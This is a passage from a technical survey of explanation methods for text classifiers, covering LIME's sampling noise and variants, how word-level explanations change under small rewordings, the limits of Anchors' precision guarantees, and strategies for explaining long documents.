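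The simplest way to reduce this variation is to use a larger sample. The variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, so halving the typical error takes four times as many model calls. Burger and colleagues' tests on text, which used up to 7,000 samples, show the same diminishing returns. For a film review, it makes sense to start with the default 5,000 samples and increase the number until the ranking of the words of interest stops changing. If two words still swap ranks at 20,000, it is better to report them as tied than to make more calls.

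Averaging the coefficients of ten runs with 5,000 samples each reduces the noise about as much as a single run with 50,000, and takes the same amount of computation. Separate runs also show how much each coefficient varies. The average should include the coefficients of all words, not only those in each run's top ten, because a word that drops out of the list in some runs has no coefficient there. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work that averaged LIME's output this way, but on images.

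A wider bandwidth also makes LIME more stable, but it changes what the coefficients describe, so stability is a poor reason to choose a bandwidth. In the earlier example with "not good", widening the bandwidth changed the sign of the coefficient for "good".

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, sets the sample count separately for each explanation. It builds on a version of LIME that selects features one at a time, always taking the one that correlates most strongly with what the surrogate has not yet explained. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability p that a new sample would reverse their order. If p is above a chosen limit, such as 5%, it increases the sample to

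n′ = n × (z_limit / z_p)²

and starts the selection again. Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to each probability, which is 1.645 for 5% and 1.04 for 15%. If 5,000 samples leave a 15% chance of a reversal, S-LIME therefore asks for about 12,500. When two features matter equally, no sample is large enough to separate them, so the user also has to set a maximum.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from hospital records with 600 features. For one patient, LIME's top-five lists from 20 runs with 1,000 samples each had an average Jaccard index of 0.26. S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000 samples, reached 1.0. This shows that S-LIME can find a large enough sample, but it is weak evidence of efficiency, since ordinary LIME would also have improved with more samples. None of the experiments used text. The kind of test S-LIME uses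 would work with the official LIME package for lists of up to six words, because the package selects those words one at a time, but it would need changes for longer lists.

BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, measures the uncertainty in each coefficient instead of trying to remove it. It gives a range of plausible values for each one, so a reader can see when the ranges of two words overlap. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a counterpart that doesn't require the user to choose a prior, an assumption about the coefficients made before seeing any data. BayesLIME's main experiments used tables and images. For text, the bootstrap described above gives similar ranges from a single ordinary run.

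### GLIME: drawing texts where they count

Ordinary LIME wastes model calls by drawing many perturbed texts far from the original and then giving them little weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds the weights into the random draw. A text that would have had half the weight is now half as likely to be drawn, and all drawn texts count equally. With enough samples, this version of GLIME gives the same coefficients as LIME.

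GLIME was much more stable than ordinary LIME on images. At a bandwidth of 0.25, ordinary LIME's top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across ten seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. Ordinary LIME is unstable here because it uses a much steeper weighting for images than for text. With 20 image regions, a copy that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so practically all the samples are useless and the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero.

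In the text version, a copy that lacks half the words still has a weight of 0.50 at the default bandwidth, so drawing texts in proportion to their weights would help much less. By the same calculation as before, it would lower the noise factor from about 16 to 12, saving roughly a quarter of the model calls. The benefit is greater at a narrow bandwidth of 0.1, where the factor would fall from about 45 to 18.

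Tan and colleagues also tested GLIME on 100 film reviews with DistilBERT and found it more stable than LIME at every bandwidth and sample count, especially at narrow bandwidths. GLIME is the only LIME variant named here with a published result on text. But ordinary LIME's R² was close to zero at a bandwidth of 0.25 in this test, which would be surprising with the text version's default weights and suggests that the test used a steeper weighting. Users of the official package with its default settings may therefore not see an improvement of the same size.

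### DLIME: replacing random texts with training examples

*DLIME* (2019) removes the randomness, so the same case always gets the same explanation. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar examples, finds the cluster that best matches the case, and fits the linear model to the examples in that cluster. It was designed for medical diagnosis systems, which typically use a fixed set of measurements for every patient.

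The method requires the training data, which users of a commercial classifier rarely have. Zhou and colleagues add that the quality of the clusters depends on the size of the dataset and that there may be too few examples close to the case being explained. Tan and colleagues also warn that the resulting explanation may not be a good local approximation of the classifier.

These problems are likely to be worse for text, because two film reviews may share little beyond common words such as "the" and "film", whereas patient records contain the same set of measurements. If "unwatchable" appears in only one review in the cluster, the linear model cannot separate its effect from that of the other words in that review. The explanation could then be wrong about which word decided the label, even though it would be identical in every run.

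## How much explanations change when the text is slightly reworded

Rewording fragility is the extent to which an explanation changes when the text is slightly reworded but the prediction stays the same. For example, if a patient writes "truly sick" instead of "really sick" and the classifier predicts the same illness, most readers would expect the explanation to stay the same too. An explanation can be fragile in this way even if it is identical every time the method is run on the original text.

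### The rewording test

The test compares explanations of two texts that differ by a few near-synonyms:

1. Explain the original text ten times with different random seeds and average the overlap between runs. This is the rerun baseline.
2. Replace a few words, for example one in ten, with near-synonyms of the same part of speech. Leave the explanation's top words as they are.
3. Run the classifier on the edited text. Discard the edit if the label changes, and record any change in probability.
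4. Read both texts and discard the edit if it changes the meaning.
5. Explain the edited text ten times and compare these explanations with those of the original.
6. Subtract the result from the rerun baseline. The difference is the part of the change that sampling noise doesn't explain.

The baseline is needed only for methods that vary from run to run. For attention, one explanation of each text is enough.

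The top words stay fixed because replacing one of the top five limits the overlap to 0.8, even if the replacement takes the same place in the list. If a top word is edited, counting its replacement as the same word when comparing the lists avoids this limit.

The measured change also depends on how the edits are chosen. Random synonyms show the effect of ordinary rewording, while a search for the most damaging edits shows roughly the worst case. Noise can exaggerate the result of such a search. Suppose that one in five reruns of the explanation for an unedited text loses at least two of the original top five words. If a search then compared ten edits that had no effect, there would be an 89% chance that at least one appeared to cause such a loss. The remedy is to explain the chosen text again with new seeds and use only those explanations in the comparison.

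### LIME on three datasets

In 2023, Burger and colleagues introduced XAIFooler, a program that searches for small edits that change a LIME explanation as much as possible. The search had to keep the label the same and could not replace the top words. It could change at most 10% of the words, or three words in a short text. The table shows the share of top words that remained at the top. Each cell lists the results for DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, in that order.

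| Texts | Top words compared | Plain rerun | Random synonyms | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.72 |
| Symptoms | 3 | 0.88, 0.85, 0.76 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.67 |
| Gender bias | 2 | 0.89, 0.87, 0.93 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.78 |

For film reviews classified with DistilBERT, rerunning the explanation on unchanged text replaced an average of 0.85 of the top five words. Targeted edits replaced 1.25, so the edits themselves account for about 0.4 of a word. Random synonyms replaced no more words than a rerun did. With the other two classifiers, random synonyms had a small effect, and targeted edits replaced about half a word more than a rerun.

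Random synonyms had a much larger effect on the gender-bias sentences. These sentences average only 11 tokens, so three edits can change more than a quarter of the text. The random edits also preserved meaning less well than the targeted ones, according to an automatic similarity score.

Other measures make LIME look more fragile. For film reviews with DistilBERT, the average shift in rank of the top words rose from 4.9 on a rerun to 10.4 after targeted edits, and their rank correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Words that fall a long way strongly affect the average shift. In a long review, dozens of words have small, similar coefficients, so a slight drop in one can move a word from fifth place to thirtieth. The edits would thus have a modest effect for someone who uses LIME only to list the top five words, but a large one for someone who relies on their order.

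The edits can look harmless. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking of words. But the edited texts were less natural on average. For the film reviews with DistilBERT, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose from 33 to 67.

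Some changes come from how LIME counts words. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", and that word rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. LIME treats repeated words as one feature, so the edit combined the effects of the two words. The new ranking may correctly describe the edited tweet, but a reader who saw only the two rankings would probably conclude that the classifier now relied on different words.

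### An earlier test with 500 samples

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* that small edits change LIME explanations substantially. Burger and colleagues later raised two objections to that study.

Sinha and colleagues used only 500 perturbed texts per explanation, which makes LIME's sampling error about 3.2 times as large as with the default 5,000. They compared targeted edits with random ones but not with reruns of the unedited text, so their results don't show how much of the change in explanations came from sampling error.

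The second objection is that the search started with the words that mattered most to the prediction. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a sometimes exasperating film". Sinha and colleagues matched words by position, so "exasperating" could take the place of "tedious" in the ranking. But the two words may affect the classifier differently, and if they do, the explanation should change.

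One set of the paper's LIME results for film-review sentences must be wrong, because the paper prints identical figures for the rank correlation and for the overlap of the top half of the words.

The first objection does not apply to the results for integrated gradients, the other method in the study, because this method involves no random sampling. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. The table shows the rank correlation between explanations of film-review sentences before and after editing at most 10% of the words.

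| Classifier | Random choice among possible edits | Most damaging edit |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| BERT, trained to resist misleading edits | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Sampling noise cannot explain these drops, so removing it would not make LIME's explanations immune to rewording. The third classifier was trained on edits designed to change its label, yet its explanations were the least stable. A classifier whose labels resist rewording can therefore still have unstable explanations. But the study did not include a BERT without this training, so it cannot show whether the training made the explanations less stable.

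### How the measure and the search change the verdict

A claim such as "LIME failed on 90% of texts" requires a rule for when an explanation has changed too much. In 2025, Burger and colleagues tested how much such failure rates depend on the similarity measure. They ran the search with each measure on 50 texts per dataset and counted how often the similarity fell below a threshold. The next table shows the results for DistilBERT on descriptions of symptoms, with a threshold of 50%. The measure in the last column gives partial credit when a word is replaced by a near-synonym. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved in the explanation's ranking.

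| Measure | Share of texts below 50% | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (their version) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard index | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.92 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0 |

LIME is fragile on nearly every text or on hardly any, depending on the measure. Burger and colleagues' version of Kendall's tau is unsuitable because it compares the lists of words place by place. If a new word enters at the top of a five-word list and pushes the others down by one, the two lists still share four words, but every place differs and the similarity is zero. LIME's ordinary instability between runs is enough to cause this, and Burger and colleagues attribute LIME's nearly 100% failure rate on this measure to it.

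The Jaccard index is strict in a different way, because two five-word lists that share three words score only 3/7, or 0.43, which is below the threshold. Giving credit for synonyms removes most of these failures, which suggests that many came from the edited words themselves. But the credit may be too generous, because it is based on the similarity of word vectors trained on Twitter text, and words with quite different meanings can have similar vectors. The figures in the last column are therefore probably too favourable to LIME.

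These results cover only short texts. Burger and colleagues estimated that the same experiment on film reviews would take about 125 days on one graphics card.

The measured success rate also depends on the search method. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compared the earlier search, which improves a text one word at a time, with a genetic algorithm that keeps several edited versions and recombines them. With RBO at p = 0.5 and the same threshold, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 50% of the symptom descriptions and the earlier search on 22%. On the gender-bias sentences, the rates were 47% and 45%. Each dataset contributed only 20 texts, so part of the difference on the symptom descriptions could be chance. Still, a failed search doesn't prove that an explanation is stable, because a better search might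 find an edit that the first one missed.

Burger and Walter also count how many edits it takes to change an explanation by a given amount, since fewer edits mean a more fragile explanation. For some texts, changing one word was enough. Replacing "really" with "truly" in a description of an illness reduced the similarity between the original and new explanations to 49%.

Their examples also show why a person should read the edited texts. In a description of a rash, the older search replaced "knees" with "hips". This edit met all the automatic requirements but moved the rash to another part of the body, so a different explanation would not be evidence of fragility.

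### Gradients and attention

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of attention in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. They examined attention and two gradient methods on five datasets with six kinds of network, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They replaced up to 40% of the words in a text with synonyms of the same part of speech, keeping the label the same, and measured the correlation between the importance scores before and after.

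Targeted edits lowered the correlation far more than random synonyms did, for every method and network. With the gradient methods, no network was clearly more robust than the others. Attention in transformers seemed more robust than attention in older networks or the gradient methods.

Ivankay and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately, changing up to 20% of the words. Attention weights changed more in later layers than in earlier ones, while heads within a layer behaved similarly. The study doesn't establish why. One possibility is that a position in a late layer already contains information from many words, so an edit anywhere in the text can affect it. People who read the classification token's weights in the last layer are therefore using some of the less robust weights.

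Some of the edits changed the meaning of the text. In one news headline, "location" became "places" and "rumsfeld" became "clinton", which made it a story about a different politician. The classifier still assigned it to world news with a probability of 0.97, down from 0.99, but the correlation between the integrated-gradients explanations of the two versions was −0.07. The automatic score for similarity of meaning stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but such scores can miss a changed name. The results therefore probably exaggerate the effect of careful rewording.

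Edits found for one network also changed the explanations of other networks, though less strongly. A later paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), looks for edits that change the explanation as much as possible while being as hard to notice as possible. This is a better test, because a large change in an explanation is only surprising if the change in the text was small.

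### What an anchor guarantees

Anchors appears to offer protection against rewording, since it promises that the label will stay the same when other words change. *MAnchors* states the guarantee formally. For a threshold τ, usually 0.95, and a small error probability δ, the method returns an anchor A for which

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

But precision is an average over the method's own perturbed texts. *A Sea of Words* notes that, by default, these texts replace words with placeholders rather than other words. None of them has "truly" where the original has "really", so the guarantee doesn't cover that edit.

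Using a language model to fill the gaps helps only a little, because the method changes about half of the words outside the anchor at once. In a text of 20 distinct words with a two-word anchor, each of the other 18 words has a 50% chance of being replaced, so the probability that at most two of them change is (1 + 18 + 153)/2¹⁸, or about 0.07%. Lightly edited texts are therefore almost absent from the sample, and all of them could get a different label without noticeably lowering the precision. That is unlikely in practice, because they are so close to the original, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

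*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) points out that an anchor's precision depends on the inputs to which people apply it. In the paper's example, an explanation of an animal-recognition system can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. One can check an anchor's precision in practice by collecting real texts that contain its words and counting how many get the predicted label, which takes one model call per text.

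An anchor can fail on real data. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example from a small model that classifies animals by their features. The model predicts "reptile" for a pit viper, and the anchor is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Ignatiev et al. used a logic-based method that considers every possible input and found that over 99% of anchors failed for at least one input on two of five tabular datasets, and over 80% failed on two more.

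La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, ran a similar check on text. They kept the anchor's words fixed and let the network's numerical representation of every other word vary within a limited region around similar words. They then checked whether any combination of these changes could alter the label.

| Network and texts | Average precision | Anchors that held for every allowed change |
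|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film-review sentences | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film-review sentences | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Nearly all the anchors had high precision, but nearly all failed the stricter check. This is possible because a single exception is enough to fail the check, while precision allows up to one in twenty. The regions also contain points that match no actual word, so some of the failures could never occur in a written text. The table therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary synonym would break an anchor. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors was never designed to guarantee that there are no exceptions. Their own method can make an anchor pass by adding as few words as possible, but it needs access to the network's internals, and they demonstrated it on small networks and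 texts of up to 100 words.

### A rewording test for Anchors

Rewording a text can also change its anchor without changing the label. None of the text studies above tested Anchors for this, and there may be no published rewording test of Anchors on text.

The closest evidence comes from tabular data. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) took 100 cases from each of three datasets and made 50 copies of each, with changes too small to affect the prediction. Anchors gave an average of 10, 7 and 14 different rules per case, while the paper's own method gave between 1.1 and 1.5. But on the first dataset, Anchors gave seven different rules even when the copies were identical, so most of its apparent sensitivity there was instability between runs.

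Rewording can change an anchor in a predictable way, because a word can drop out of the anchor when the text repeats it often enough. For the earlier rule that requires both "very" and "good", Lopardo and Garreau's results imply that replacing one of five instances of "very" with "really" changes the anchor from "good" to "very" and "good", although the rule and the label stay the same.

Because a confident prediction often has several correct anchors, the test for Anchors should compare the anchors from ten runs on each version. If the two versions give different anchors, the original anchor should be tested on perturbed copies of the edited text. If its precision is still at least 0.95, it remains a correct explanation and the software chose another one. If its precision is clearly lower, the edit has made the anchor's words less reliable at guaranteeing the prediction.

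### When the classifier's reasons have changed

An explanation that changes when the text is reworded may still be correct, because a network may treat synonyms differently. Suppose the insult filter from the section on LIME receives a message with both "idiot" and "moron", and someone changes "idiot" to "fool", a word the filter doesn't know. The probability stays at 0.95. LIME gave both insults similar coefficients before the edit, but now only "moron" has a substantial one. Both explanations are correct, and it would be a mistake for LIME to give "fool" the coefficient that "idiot" had.

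Ivankay and colleagues treat changed explanations as unfaithful because they assume that a model that gives similar texts the same answer does so for similar reasons. The insult filter is a counterexample. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that either the model or the explanation method could cause the fragility. Their results for film-review sentences also show that a classifier's output can change while its label stays the same. After four edits, DistilBERT's average confidence in the correct label had fallen from 0.97 to 0.82. RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98, but as the insult filter shows, a constant probability doesn't prove that the reasons are the same.

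Attention weights and gradients are calculated exactly for each text, so if they change when the text is reworded, the network's internal computations have changed too, though this may not have affected the label. LIME's output can also change because of sampling noise.

Deletion tests on both versions of the text can help separate these cases. Suppose the top word for a negative film review was "dull" before an edit and "long" after it, and both words appear in both versions. The test deletes each word separately from each version and records how far the probability of "negative" drops. This takes six model calls, including one for each complete text. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

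| Drop without "dull": original, edited | Drop without "long": original, edited | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.40 | The classifier's reasons changed, and both explanations followed |
| 0.40, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10 | The reasons stayed the same, and the second explanation is wrong |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.26 | The words matter about equally, so their order means little |

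The rewording studies above measure only how far two explanations differ, so they cannot distinguish between these cases. Their results are best read as upper limits on how much of the change was caused by the explanation method, for the edits they tested.

Deleting one word at a time can miss important words when another word is enough to produce the same prediction. In the original message to the insult filter, deleting "moron" changes nothing because "idiot" is still there. After the edit, the same deletion lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Comparing the two results correctly shows that the filter's reliance on "moron" has changed, but the first result alone would suggest that the word never mattered. Deleting the top two or three words together as well as separately helps avoid this mistake. Repeating the test with mask tokens is also useful, since any deletion produces an unusual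 text.

Agreement between the two explanations is not proof of faithfulness either, since people can also build models that yield misleading explanations.

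## Explaining paragraph-length texts

Longer texts cause problems for all three methods, but for different reasons. The table compares a 15-word sentence with a film review of 230 words, about 140 of them distinct. Each word counts as one token, and the sentence is assumed to repeat no words.

| | Sentence | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention weight | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| Coefficients that LIME estimates | 15 | about 140 |
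| Size of each coefficient, if all words share a total effect of 0.6 equally | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Candidates that Anchors compares in three rounds, keeping one per round | 42 | 687 |

### Attention weights and cut-off text

Attention weights sum to one regardless of the text's length. Suppose the exponential of one word's score is ten times that of every other word. Its weight is then 10/24, or 0.42, in the sentence and 10/239, or 0.04, in the review. It ranks first in both, but a rule such as "highlight every weight above 0.1" would mark it only in the sentence. Dividing each weight by the text's median weight solves this, because this word's result is 10 in both texts.

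Full attention maps also become unreadable, since each head's table grows from 225 weights to 52,900. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) found it hard to display attention across 1,000 tokens of a clinical note with existing tools, so they looked at short segments instead.

A more serious problem is that many classifiers cut off long texts. El Kacemi and colleagues studied human rights cases with a median length of 984 words, but their classifier accepts only 512 tokens. It receives at most about half of a typical case, and less than 1.5% of the longest, which has 35,416 words.

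When a classifier cuts off long texts, LIME's word deletions can bring the missing ending back into the input. If LIME deletes half the words of a 900-token text, the rest fits within the classifier's limit, and the classifier receives the ending for the first time. LIME can then give a large coefficient to a word that had no influence on the original prediction. To prevent this, users should cut the text exactly as the classifier does, explain only what remains, and show readers which part that was.

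### LIME: smaller gaps, same noise

When more words share the same total effect, the gaps between their coefficients shrink, but the sampling noise does not. In the earlier example with 5,000 samples, the difference between two coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.0098. A gap of 0.04 is about four times as large, so LIME almost never puts the two words in the wrong order. With a gap of 0.004, it does so about a third of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% would take about 81,000 samples.

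Each model call also takes more computation for a longer text. LIME uses a fixed number of samples, so only the computation per call increases. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) write in *PLEX* that the computation LIME needs grows exponentially with sentence length, which would be true if LIME had to try every combination of words.

LIME is more useful than the calculation suggests, because effects are rarely spread evenly across real texts. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a network that accepted up to 1,024 tokens to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's top ten tokens one by one. The predicted probability usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth,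 whereas deleting random tokens lowered it slowly. LIME had therefore found a few words that mattered, but the rest of its list was not very informative. The later words could still matter in the complete text, since the probability may have had little further to fall once the top words were gone.

Many of the 200 tokens in these top-ten lists were underscores, numbers or common words such as "no" and "and". LIME deletes every "and" at once, which can alter a long document in dozens of places. Miok and colleagues show that filtering out such tokens leaves medical terms such as "blood" and "ureteral". The filtered list looks more plausible, but it could hide a real fault in the classifier, such as relying on formatting marks the way the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. The filter also removes "no", which can reverse the meaning of a symptom.

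With enough features, LIME can fail on a linear model. Naylor and colleagues compared LIME's explanation of one clinical note with the true contributions in a logistic regression, and the two lists of top features shared only two words. SHAP's list matched the true one almost exactly. This is a single example, and it conflicts with Mardaoui and Garreau's finding that LIME recovers the words a linear model uses. One possible reason is that the software altered the values of the whole vocabulary instead of deleting words from the note.

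The same study shows that automatic quality scores can mislead. Naylor and colleagues also calculated infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts changes in the output when the input changes, so lower scores are better. For the logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.00184, the true contributions 0.00192 and LIME 0.00195. Because infidelity ranked SHAP, an approximation, above the true contributions, it cannot settle which explanation is more faithful.

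### Anchors: more candidates and emptier copies

A longer text gives Anchors more candidates to test. *A Sea of Words* gives a sample size that is sufficient for an exhaustive search. For a text of b words, the estimated precision of every possible anchor is within δ of its true value with a probability of at least

1 − 2ᵇ⁺¹ × exp(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of perturbed texts per anchor. The factor 2ᵇ appears because each additional word doubles the number of possible anchors. To keep the probability high, n has to grow in proportion to b/ε², where ε is the tolerance, or one minus the precision threshold. At the usual tolerance of 0.05, b/ε² is 6,000 for the sentence and 92,000 for the review. These figures leave out constants. With the constants included and 95% certainty, the formula requires about 45,000 and 520,000.

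The software usually needs less sampling than this bound suggests, because the bound covers all possible anchors at once, while the software examines a few hundred candidates and stops sampling most of them early. But the bound shows why a precision estimate that is accurate enough for a short text may not be accurate enough to choose among the many anchors of a long one.

Length also changes what precision measures. Each word outside the anchor has a 50% chance of being kept, so the share kept is usually between 25% and 75% in the sentence, but nearly always between 43% and 57% in the review. An anchor's precision in a long text therefore measures almost only how the classifier treats texts with about half their words missing. About 90 of the review's 230 words also repeat an earlier one, which makes a word the classifier requires more likely to drop out of the anchor.

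### Sentences first, then words

A text of 140 distinct words may have only a dozen sentences. Treating sentences as the units makes the problem small enough to solve exactly, and a second stage can then look for the words that matter:

1. Cut the text to the part that the classifier receives and split it into sentences. For contracts and medical notes, clauses or headed sections may work better.
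2. If there are 12 sentences, run the classifier on all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of them. This takes fewer calls than LIME's default of 5,000.
3. Fit LIME's linear model to the results, with one coefficient per sentence.
4. Select the two or three sentences with the largest coefficients, ignoring signs.
5. Keep the other sentences intact, and run LIME or Anchors on the words of the selected ones.
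6. Delete the top words from the full text and check that the probability changes as the explanation implies.

Because step 2 leaves out no combination, the sentence coefficients contain no sampling noise, and a second run gives the same result.

To match what ordinary LIME would converge to, the fit in step 3 needs adjusted weights. LIME draws every number of deletions equally often, but most of the 4,096 combinations lack about half the sentences. The usual weight of each combination with s missing sentences should therefore be divided by the number of ways to choose s sentences from 12, which is 12 for one missing sentence and 924 for six.

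The same 4,096 results also give the exact precision of every sentence anchor. The precision of a two-sentence anchor, for example, comes from the 1,024 combinations that contain both sentences. Users can therefore get both kinds of explanation without further model calls.

With 13 sentences, the number of combinations rises to 8,192. For longer texts, users can combine neighbouring sentences or return to random sampling. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) suggests making the sample proportional to the number of units, for example ten samples per unit, which would be 120 calls for 12 sentences. The difference between two coefficients would then have a standard deviation of about 0.06 by the earlier noise formula, small enough to find one dominant sentence but too large to rank similar ones.

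### What the two stages can miss

Opposite effects can cancel within a sentence. In "The acting is superb, but the plot is dull", "superb" and "dull" may both matter a great deal while the sentence has a coefficient near zero, so the first stage would discard the sentence.

A clue that occurs in every sentence is also easy to miss. If a classifier relies on an actor's name that appears ten times, removing one or two sentences barely changes the prediction. Ordinary LIME would find the name because it deletes all occurrences together. Deleting each of the 140 distinct words from the full text in turn can reveal both kinds of mistake and takes only 140 classifier calls.

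The second stage has a different weakness. If five sentences condemn a film and LIME alters only one, the other four keep the probability almost unchanged. Explaining the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability makes small changes near 0 or 1 easier to measure. For example, when the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the odds fall from 99 to about 32.

The result also depends on how the first stage scores the units. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes a faster method that removes one paragraph at a time, keeps the highest-scoring paragraphs and then removes their sentences one at a time. It assumes that the effects of removing each sentence add up to roughly the effect of removing the paragraph. This assumption fails for the insult filter from the section on LIME. If "idiot" and "moron" appear in different sentences of one paragraph, removing either sentence alone changes nothing,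 but removing the paragraph lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. If they appear in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero and the method discards them. Trying all combinations avoids this error.

The units should follow the structure of the document. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) tested this on page images, where LIME usually hides patches of similar pixels. Units that followed the page layout gave more consistent and faithful explanations and needed fewer altered copies. They also helped reveal that the classifier relied on identification codes printed on the pages. The experiment did not involve plain text, but a medical note with headings and lists presents a similar choice of units.

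### Results on contracts, court cases and reviews

The strongest results for a staged approach come from *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A small, cheap model first selects the most relevant paragraphs, then the most relevant sentences within them. The large model being explained then classifies copies of the text in which only the words of the selected passages vary. The researchers tested the method on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The table shows how far the probability of GPT-4o's answer fell when they removed the top-ranked words.

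| Words removed | Contracts: plain LIME | Contracts: Focus-LIME | Papers: plain LIME | Papers: Focus-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.41 |

Plain LIME found nothing useful, but it had only 1,000 samples per document, too few to determine thousands of coefficients. The paper's example contract has 6,000 words. The small model's own explanations also scored zero, even with 10,000 samples, so a larger sample alone was not enough. A version of Focus-LIME without the small model did about as well as the full method, which suggests that narrowing the text matters more than which model narrows it.

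Liu and colleagues also compared the highlights with passages that lawyers had marked as evidence. When Focus-LIME highlighted twice as many words as the lawyers had, its highlights included 91% of the words the lawyers had marked. This is good evidence of plausibility, and users of a contract system often want to find the right clause.

For film reviews averaging 228 words, the gain was smaller. Liu and colleagues started with ordinary LIME, fixed the least important word in place, explained the text again and repeated the process. The best explanation from these rounds beat the first by 11.4% on average in the deletion test, and by 32.2% when they removed only the top ten words. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best explanation with the same test they used to score it. The first explanation was also a candidate, so the chosen one could not score worse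 than the first.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their methods, which score sentences before phrases or words, were more faithful than existing versions of SHAP and LIME. They tested summarisation and question answering, not classification. They gave the LIME baseline the same units and at least as many model calls, so the advantage over LIME came from how their methods sampled, not from using sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the simplest form of their approach, selecting only the top-ranked sentence and then explaining its words.

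El Kacemi and colleagues measured sufficiency on court cases by keeping only the top-ranked tokens. SHAP scored 0.129 with 1% of the tokens (about five in a full 512-token input) and 0.128 with 10% (about 51). Integrated gradients scored 0.128 and 0.124. Keeping ten times as many tokens made almost no difference, and two quite different methods scored nearly the same, so the scores may mostly reflect what the classifier returns for an almost empty text. Comparing them with the random-word baseline described earlier would test this.

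SHAP used only 128 perturbed texts per case in that study to limit computation. Computation also limits how many documents researchers explain. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) presents LIME and SHAP explanations for ten documents, because each needed hundreds of model calls, and does not measure the explanations' faithfulness. Explanations can still be slow when the units are larger. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), LIME treated ten whole documents as its units and took 28.7 seconds on average, including answer generation.

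Another way to handle length is to shorten the text before classifying it. *TT-XAI* (2025) reduces clinical notes to keywords because long notes often produce noisy explanations. The explanation shows how the classifier treats the keywords, not how it would have treated the full note, so this approach suits a new system better than an audit of an existing one.

### How many highlighted words a reader can use

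The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study typically looked at five to ten features. That is a third or more of the words in a 15-word sentence, but only 2% to 4% of those in a 230-word review. Scattered words are also hard to interpret without their context.

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how much text people need to classify a review. They showed participants only 10% to 50% of the words in 100 film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. A model trained to select its own evidence chose the words. With 10% of the words, participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when the words were chosen at random. Their accuracy improved with more words and began to level off at about 40%, or 92 words of the 230-word review.

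An explanation doesn't need to highlight 92 words, because readers normally have the whole text in front of them and highlights only need to direct their attention. But the result suggests that isolated words are a poor substitute for sentences. A practical format for a review is to mark the two or three most important sentences and emphasise up to five words within them. Miok and colleagues' deletion test supports emphasising only a few words, since little changed after the third or fourth word was deleted.

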